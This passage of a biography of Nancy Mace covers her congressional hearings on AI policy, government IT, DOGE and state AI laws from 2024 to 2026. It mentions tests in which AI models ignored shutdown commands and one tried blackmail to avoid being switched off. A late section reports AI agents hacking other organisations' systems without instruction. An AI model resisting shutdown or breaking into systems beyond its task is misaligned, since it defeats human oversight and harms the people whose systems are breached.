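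Mace described parts of the order imprecisely. She said firms had to share their secrets "on a daily basis", whereas the word in the order was "ongoing". Her prepared remarks referred to companies considering "powerful new AI systems", but she left out "powerful" when she spoke, which made the duty seem to apply to every developer. The prepared remarks also called the order the longest ever issued. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, one of her own witnesses, testified that it was the third longest, after a 1951 order containing the manual for military courts and a 1980 revision of it.

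Chilson gave the fullest version of the legal case in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). He said the act exists to protect the country's ability to produce what it needs for defence, and nothing threatened its ability to produce AI. Even if something had, he argued, reporting rules would not increase production. He said the act also did not allow a president to move before Congress, which was considering 28 bills on AI. He also objected that the order defined AI so broadly that it could cover ordinary business software. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, think tanks that favour light regulation, agreed that the order went too far. They contrasted it with the hands-off policy of the 1990s, which they credited for America's lead over Europe in internet companies.

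Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether any government had used the act to extract information before. Thierer and Chilson knew of no earlier case, but there were many. Section 705 of the act allows the government to collect information from companies, and the Commerce Department had long used it to send them compulsory surveys about the industries that supply the military. Those surveys ask about capacity and supply chains, so one can still doubt that the section covered safety tests on chatbots.

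Connolly defended the order on other grounds. He quoted witnesses chosen by Republicans for the December hearing who had called the order an important first step, and he dismissed complaints about its length. His main argument was that when one branch of government fails to act on something urgent, the others have to, and that Biden had "done what Congress ought to do". Congress had passed 31 laws since January 2023, about half of them to name post offices. None of the AI bills had become law, and he thought it unlikely that any would.

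The Democrats' witness, Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings, described the order as preparation rather than overreach. It followed two years of public work, including a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and safety promises from leading companies. She thought clear expectations would help firms invest and that, if Washington did nothing, the states, China and others would write the rules. She was the only witness who trusted the Commerce Department to keep the data safe, and she thought her colleagues were confusing the reporting rules with government surveillance. She said the president had turned to the Defense Production Act because Congress had not acted, and that the problem would go away if Congress did.

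That is a reason to want the rules, but it doesn't show that the president had the power to make them. Timmons told Connolly that slowness in Congress "does not give the President the right to legislate for us". Mace had the stronger argument on that point, since neither Connolly nor Turner Lee cited any wording in the act that supported section 4.2. Her security argument was weaker. The risk of theft was real, but she did not explain how the government would otherwise learn that a company had built a model dangerous enough to threaten national security, and she had said herself that such dangers existed.

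Her side also disagreed about what should replace the order. Thierer wanted Congress to override state and local AI laws before they became a patchwork. Burlison asked whether it would not be better to let the states experiment.

No court appears to have ruled on whether the act authorised the reporting rules. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but had not finalised it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

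### Unidentified anomalous phenomena

Mace's best-known hearing of 2024 was on unidentified anomalous phenomena, the government's current term for UFOs. Her subcommittee held it jointly with the national security subcommittee on 13 November. The national security subcommittee had held a widely watched hearing on its own in July 2023, at which the former intelligence officer David Grusch alleged that the government was hiding crashed craft. The witnesses in 2024 included Luis Elizondo, a former Defense Department official, and Tim Gallaudet, a retired rear admiral. Elizondo testified that technology not made by any government was monitoring military sites around the world. None of the witnesses produced physical proof, and the Pentagon office that investigates sightings had reported in March that it had found no evidence of extraterrestrial technology.

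## Second term as chair, the governor's race and departure, 2025 and 2026

Mace remained chair of the technology subcommittee when the 119th Congress began in January 2025. The subcommittee was now smaller, with six Republicans and four Democrats. Shontel Brown of Ohio became its ranking member, replacing Gerald Connolly, who had become ranking member of the full Oversight Committee and died that May. With Trump, a fellow Republican, back in the White House, most of what Mace said about AI in 2025 supported the administration's policy.

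### Old computers and DOGE

On 29 April 2025 Mace held a hearing on the government's outdated computer systems, which she called "a total nightmare for taxpayers". She credited Trump, Elon Musk and the "DOGE team" with finally fixing them in the House Oversight Committee's announcement, *Mace to Hold Hearing on Unlocking Government Efficiency Through IT Modernization* (2025). DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was a cost-cutting office that Trump had created in January and that Musk led in practice. Under the order creating it, DOGE was also responsible for modernising federal software. Mace's three witnesses, Suzette Kent, Margaret Graves and Maria Roat, had each served as the government's chief information officer or a deputy.

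A bipartisan House task force had found that the government spent over $100 billion a year on information technology and cybersecurity, about 80% of it on keeping existing systems running. Mace said DOGE's upgrade would save billions and keep fraudsters away from sensitive information. In June, Democrats argued at length that DOGE itself was the danger to that information.

### The hearing of 5 June 2025

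Mace presided in Comer's place when the full committee met on 5 June to discuss the government's use of AI. Her opening statement, in the House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), urged agencies to use more AI, for instance to spot fraud before a payment goes out. She blamed slow progress on old systems that do not work with new ones, cumbersome buying rules and poor data management. She was "relieved" that Trump had rescinded the 2023 AI order, parts of which she had supported a year earlier, and spoke of the "disastrous impacts" of Biden's policies.

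She also reintroduced her 2023 training bill that day, under a slightly different name. The House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Hearing Examining the Federal Government’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it the AI Training Extension Act and says it is meant to give federal employees the "AI literacy and skills" to use the technology across the government.

Two witnesses from technology companies gave details that supported her argument. Bhavin Shah, the head of Moveworks, said his firm had spent three and a half years and more than $8.5 million to become "ready" for FedRAMP, the security approval that online services need before agencies can use them. Smaller firms could not afford that. Linda Miller, a former federal auditor who founded the anti-fraud company TrackLight, said agencies already faced almost 25 AI requirements in law and guidance and still hardly used AI. She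 feared that the compliance work was slowing them down. Miller's point was awkward for Mace, who had spent much of 2023 criticizing agencies for missing such requirements. Miller wanted Congress to let agencies try out AI projects in controlled settings with some rules suspended.

Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat present, said he could not have the usual friendly conversation about computers while ignoring DOGE. He cited reports that it had fed Americans' personal information into unvetted AI software and put Musk's chatbot, Grok, onto Homeland Security systems without approval. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at the Harvard Kennedy School invited by the Democrats, said DOGE had copied huge databases and removed the controls that protected them. He told members to assume that foreign adversaries now had the data too. This advice was precautionary, as the only intrusion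 he cited was a Russian attempt to use a DOGE employee's credentials. He had a stronger case about the danger of combining records that agencies had kept apart, since anyone who broke in would then get all of them.

Mace praised DOGE in April but did not mention it in her opening statement in June. By then, Musk had left the government and was attacking the Republican budget bill.

Lynch ended his statement by moving to subpoena Musk. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, moved to set the motion aside. Mace called a voice vote and declared that Higgins had won, although Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat, counted only six Republicans in the room. When Lynch asked for a recorded vote, Mace suspended the meeting for about 15 minutes until the clerk was ready. Democrats accused her of waiting for Republicans to arrive. Mace said the clerk needed to get her paperwork and sit down. She refused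 to let the Democrats' clerk call the roll, and told members who kept interrupting that they would look good in their social media clips. By the time the vote took place, enough Republicans had arrived to win it 21 to 19, so the delay probably saved Musk from a subpoena.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

The budget bill that Musk was attacking would also have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI. The House had passed it on 22 May by 215 to 214. Mace voted for it, and any one Republican could have defeated it by switching sides.

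Mace did not mention the moratorium in her opening statement on 5 June, but her colleagues argued about it. Higgins said states could still debate and pass AI laws but not enforce them. Thierer, who had testified for Mace's side in 2024, agreed and added that general laws and criminal law would still apply. The exemption for general laws mattered, but being free to pass AI laws was of little use to states that could not enforce them for a decade. Thierer argued that conflicting state rules would raise costs for developers and therefore for the government as a customer. He cited a technology trade association's estimate that overriding those rules would benefit the federal budget by up to $269 billion over ten years.

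Melanie Stansbury, a New Mexico Democrat, asked Thierer what the Commerce Department would do with the $500 million for computer systems that accompanied the moratorium, and he did not know. She said she agreed with everything Marjorie Taylor Greene had said against the moratorium in the House the day before. Greene had voted for the bill and then announced that she hadn't known the provision was in it. Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, submitted an article to show that states could regulate AI responsibly.

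Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, had a more basic objection to the hearing. He cited tests in which AI models had ignored commands to shut down, and another in which a model from the AI company Anthropic tried to blackmail the people it expected to switch it off. He could not believe that the committee was urging agencies to adopt such systems, least of all for nuclear security, before anyone had solved these problems. Miller replied that frameworks for responsible AI existed because of such problems. Perry said he wanted proof that the systems worked rather than "consideration".

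The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The same day, Mace announced a bipartisan roundtable for 22 July, where Anthropic, Knightscope and Fiddler AI were to demonstrate their products. Knightscope makes security robots, and Fiddler AI sells tools for monitoring AI systems. In the House Oversight Committee's *Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation Chair Mace Announces Bipartisan* (2025), she said she wanted to "unleash AI the right way" and to do so "effectively, responsibly, and without crushing innovation".

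### "Shaping Tomorrow"

Mace made her fullest case for American leadership in AI on 17 September 2025, at a subcommittee hearing called "Shaping Tomorrow". She compared AI to the space race and the competition over nuclear technology. In her prepared remarks, published by the House Oversight Committee as *Mace Opens Hearing on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she said the leading country would shape AI's standards and ethics as well as profit from it. If America failed, she said, this influence would pass to adversaries "who do not share our values". She did not predict how soon AI would match human intelligence, noting that experts' estimates ranged from a few years to many decades.

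According to the transcript in the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), Mace asked Kinsey Fabrizio, the president of the Consumer Technology Association, why a ten-year pause on state AI laws was so important. She said that states' rights had to be balanced against innovation and that China, Russia and Iran "do not have any guardrails". She then answered much of the question herself, saying that AI was a federal matter because it was interstate commerce and that "a patchwork in every state" made it hard for companies to operate.

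Fabrizio said that small firms could not cope with "a thousand different potential laws". State legislators had introduced that many AI bills that year, but most had not passed. Nicol Turner Lee, again the Democrats' witness, gave the more useful figure of just over a hundred measures enacted in 38 states since January, which is still a lot for a small company to follow. But the moratorium would have suspended state rules before Congress had written any of its own. When Eric Burlison asked Fabrizio, whose association represents more than 1,200 companies, which specific federal rule she wanted, she could not name one. Burlison, who in 2024 had wondered whether states should be free to experiment, now complained that without a national privacy law one state could "squelch this industry".

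Samuel Hammond, the chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gave Mace a more specific account of the race with China. He thought the two countries were about equal in talent and that China might have more data to train on, so America's lead depended on computer chips. He saw electricity as America's weak point. He said China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity the year before, while the United States had added "approximately zero" because new renewables had only replaced old coal plants. His figure for the United States was too low. The country added tens of gigawatts in 2024, mostly solar power and batteries, and retired much less, though China was building far faster.

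Mace wanted to power data centres with small nuclear reactors. She said Japan and France already had them, but neither country had one in commercial operation. Hammond supported nuclear power but did not expect new American reactors before the 2030s.

Mace asked how to keep chips from China. Hammond's first answer was to stop approving their sale, a criticism of the Trump administration, which had agreed that summer to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China. He also described smuggling through companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan, and recommended a Senate bill to give American buyers first refusal on chips meant for China. Mace asked whether the House had a version, and he said he didn't think it did yet.

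She also asked what worried him most about AI systems that could build their own successors. Hammond said he feared losing control, either of the systems themselves or of their spread as they became cheaper. Mace pictured an AI that could hack "every system, every grid everywhere all at the same time". She called attacks on things like personal medical records one of her greatest concerns.

The Democrats agreed that China was a rival. Brown said the Chinese Communist Party was pursuing technological dominance and targeting American institutions, and Turner Lee agreed that China was the greatest threat. But they objected to what a policy built around that threat would leave out. Turner Lee said that if beating China was the main goal, consumer protection would "fall to the wayside". Fraudsters were already using cloned voices to persuade old people to send money to supposed relatives, and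 biased systems could deny people loans. She wanted independent audits and human oversight of automated decisions. She also argued that cuts to research and limits on immigration would damage America's position in the race with China, since first-generation immigrants had founded or co-founded 77% of the top AI companies.

Turner Lee defended the states' role, saying their attorneys general were trying "to keep our grandmothers safe from AI", not to compete with China. Mace replied that scams already existed, and described a fraudulent email she had warned her family about. Her reply did not answer the point, because old kinds of fraud are no reason to stop states from acting on new ones, particularly when Congress has not acted.

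Jobs were the Democrats' other concern. Brown said Black workers were especially likely to hold the jobs most at risk from automation. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia said he had expected to meet mostly laid-off federal workers at a job fair in his district, but found even more computing students and graduates who could not get hired. He said he was seeing companies replace an IT department of 40 people with AI and about five staff. Fabrizio predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed and recommended retraining. Hammond was also fairly optimistic, but said the government's 46 existing employment and training programmes tended not to work well. Subramanyam agreed about the programmes and admitted he had no solution of his own.

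Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, pressed the witnesses just as hard. He recalled that politicians had told coal miners to learn to code, and asked what those miners must be thinking now. Mace had promised "new opportunities for American workers" in her opening statement, but asked nothing about jobs in either round of questions.

### Intimate images and crimes against children

Mace's earlier work on intimate images became much more personal in 2025. In a speech to the House on 10 February, she accused several men of sexual crimes, including secretly filming women. The men deny the accusations. She also used the speech to promote bills that would strengthen the criminal law against secret recording and let victims sue.

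The Take It Down Act went further than any of her own bills. It made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The House passed it on 28 April 2025 by 409 votes to 2. Mace did not vote against it; the two opponents were Burlison and Thomas Massie of Kentucky. Her first deepfake bill also covered making a deepfake, and its maximum sentence was longer than the new law's two years for images of adults. But her bill did not require platforms to remove images, which is what many victims need first.

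In January 2026 she organised a roundtable on how criminals use technology to exploit women and children. The House Oversight Committee's *Mace Announces Bipartisan Roundtable on Crimes Against Children in the Digital Age* (2026) lists Brad Russ, who runs a training centre for police and prosecutors, and Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, which supports survivors of sexual violence. The programme included a demonstration of software that police use in such cases. Mace said criminals' methods were becoming more complicated and that law enforcement had to "be able to keep up".

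### The race for governor

Mace announced at The Citadel on 4 August 2025 that she would run for governor. Governor Henry McMaster could not seek another term. Her rivals for the Republican nomination included Lieutenant Governor Pamela Evette, state Attorney General Alan Wilson and US Representative Ralph Norman.

She wanted Trump's endorsement, but a month later she defied him over Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial on sex-trafficking charges. Massie and Ro Khanna had started a discharge petition to force a House vote on a bill requiring the Justice Department to release its files on Epstein. The petition needed 218 signatures, and Trump opposed it. Mace, Massie, Greene and Lauren Boebert were the only Republicans who signed, and Mace kept her name on it despite pressure from the White House. It reached 218 signatures in November. Trump then dropped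 his opposition, and the bill passed the House with one vote against.

Trump endorsed Evette. The petition may have contributed, but Evette had other advantages with him, including her position as lieutenant governor under McMaster, one of his earliest supporters in 2016. Mace had also broken with Trump before, over the attack on the Capitol.

Mace finished fifth in the primary on 9 June 2026, with about 12% of the vote. She had won a majority in each of her three congressional primaries, but those were held in one coastal district, and the governor's race was statewide. She then endorsed Wilson, even though in her February 2025 speech she had accused him of failing to act on her allegations, an accusation he denied.

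### The hearing on AI-enabled cyber incidents

In the second half of 2026, the kind of hacking Mace had worried about began on a smaller scale. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into other organisations' computers. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a series of such hacks over six months by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. In one, models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. In many cases no human had asked the agent to break the law.

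Mace's subcommittee examined the problem on 2 December 2026, a month before she was due to leave Congress. It met jointly with the subcommittee on economic growth, energy policy and regulatory affairs, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026). Burlison, who chaired the other subcommittee, also gave an opening statement, which the Targeted News Service carried.

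Mace suggested that private organisations might need to lead in strengthening cybersecurity safeguards, White reported in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. This idea has some merit where companies are protecting their own networks. Sam Rubin of the security firm Palo Alto Networks testified that attacks now produce too much data, too quickly, for people to handle without AI, and that too few organisations had adopted AI defences. But Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, said that many organisations could not afford to keep up and that the government "needs to stand in" for them. In his testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), Leiserson called for "Congressional leadership to shore up our institutions".

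It is harder to see why AI developers should lead on safeguards against their own agents. Neil Chilson, one of Mace's witnesses against the 2023 AI order, said part of the cause was that the companies had deliberately lowered their technical guardrails during testing. METR, which evaluates AI models, had reached the same conclusion.

Burlison preferred to begin with the laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers. He wanted to know "where our existing laws are inadequate before we start writing new ones", and warned that if a regulation took two or three years to write, the technology would have changed before it arrived. Johnson points to one inadequacy in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The act requires a person to have intended the unauthorised access, which is hard to prove when an agent broke in without being told to. Josh Hawley,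 a Republican senator from Missouri, had already suggested changing the act to make developers criminally liable.

Chilson thought regulators could avoid the problem by looking at what people had done beforehand. He said the incidents "trace back to human decisions" because people had designed the test environments, handed out the credentials and supervised the runs. He thought the law could require those people to take reasonable care, and he wanted the Federal Trade Commission to use its power over unfair and deceptive business practices. White reports that if this gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophes, Chilson was open to a new duty to reduce grave risks from the most powerful models. That was a considerable concession from a critic of Biden's reporting rules, although the new duty would concern taking care rather than reporting.

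Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, said Congress should go further and require companies to test their strongest models for dangerous hacking abilities before release, report serious incidents to regulators and give independent evaluators enough access to check the safeguards. Leiserson also wanted better incident reporting. The government had still not put into effect a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, so it knew about only some of them. Trump and the leading developers had agreed on safety commitments that included independent evaluations, but the commitments were not binding.

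Democrats on the committee promised investigations and new rules once they took over in January. Maxwell Frost of Florida said that companies whose models could carry out such break-ins "have to be responsible for securing the systems they operate". In November, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy had outlined the SAFE AI Act, a bill that would require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and disclose how much of their research AI was doing, with civil penalties for violations.

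The case for mandatory reporting was stronger than in 2024. Biden's authority to impose it had been in doubt, but Congress's authority to do so is not, and by December 2026 the developers' own models had carried out some of the hacks. Even the better use of existing law that Burlison and Chilson wanted would depend on regulators learning about the incidents in time.

### Leaving Congress

Democrats won control of the House in November 2026, so Mace would have lost the subcommittee chair even if she had stayed in Congress. Nancy Lacore, who takes over Mace's seat in January, is the first Democrat to win it since Cunningham in 2018. Mace says she will return to the private sector.
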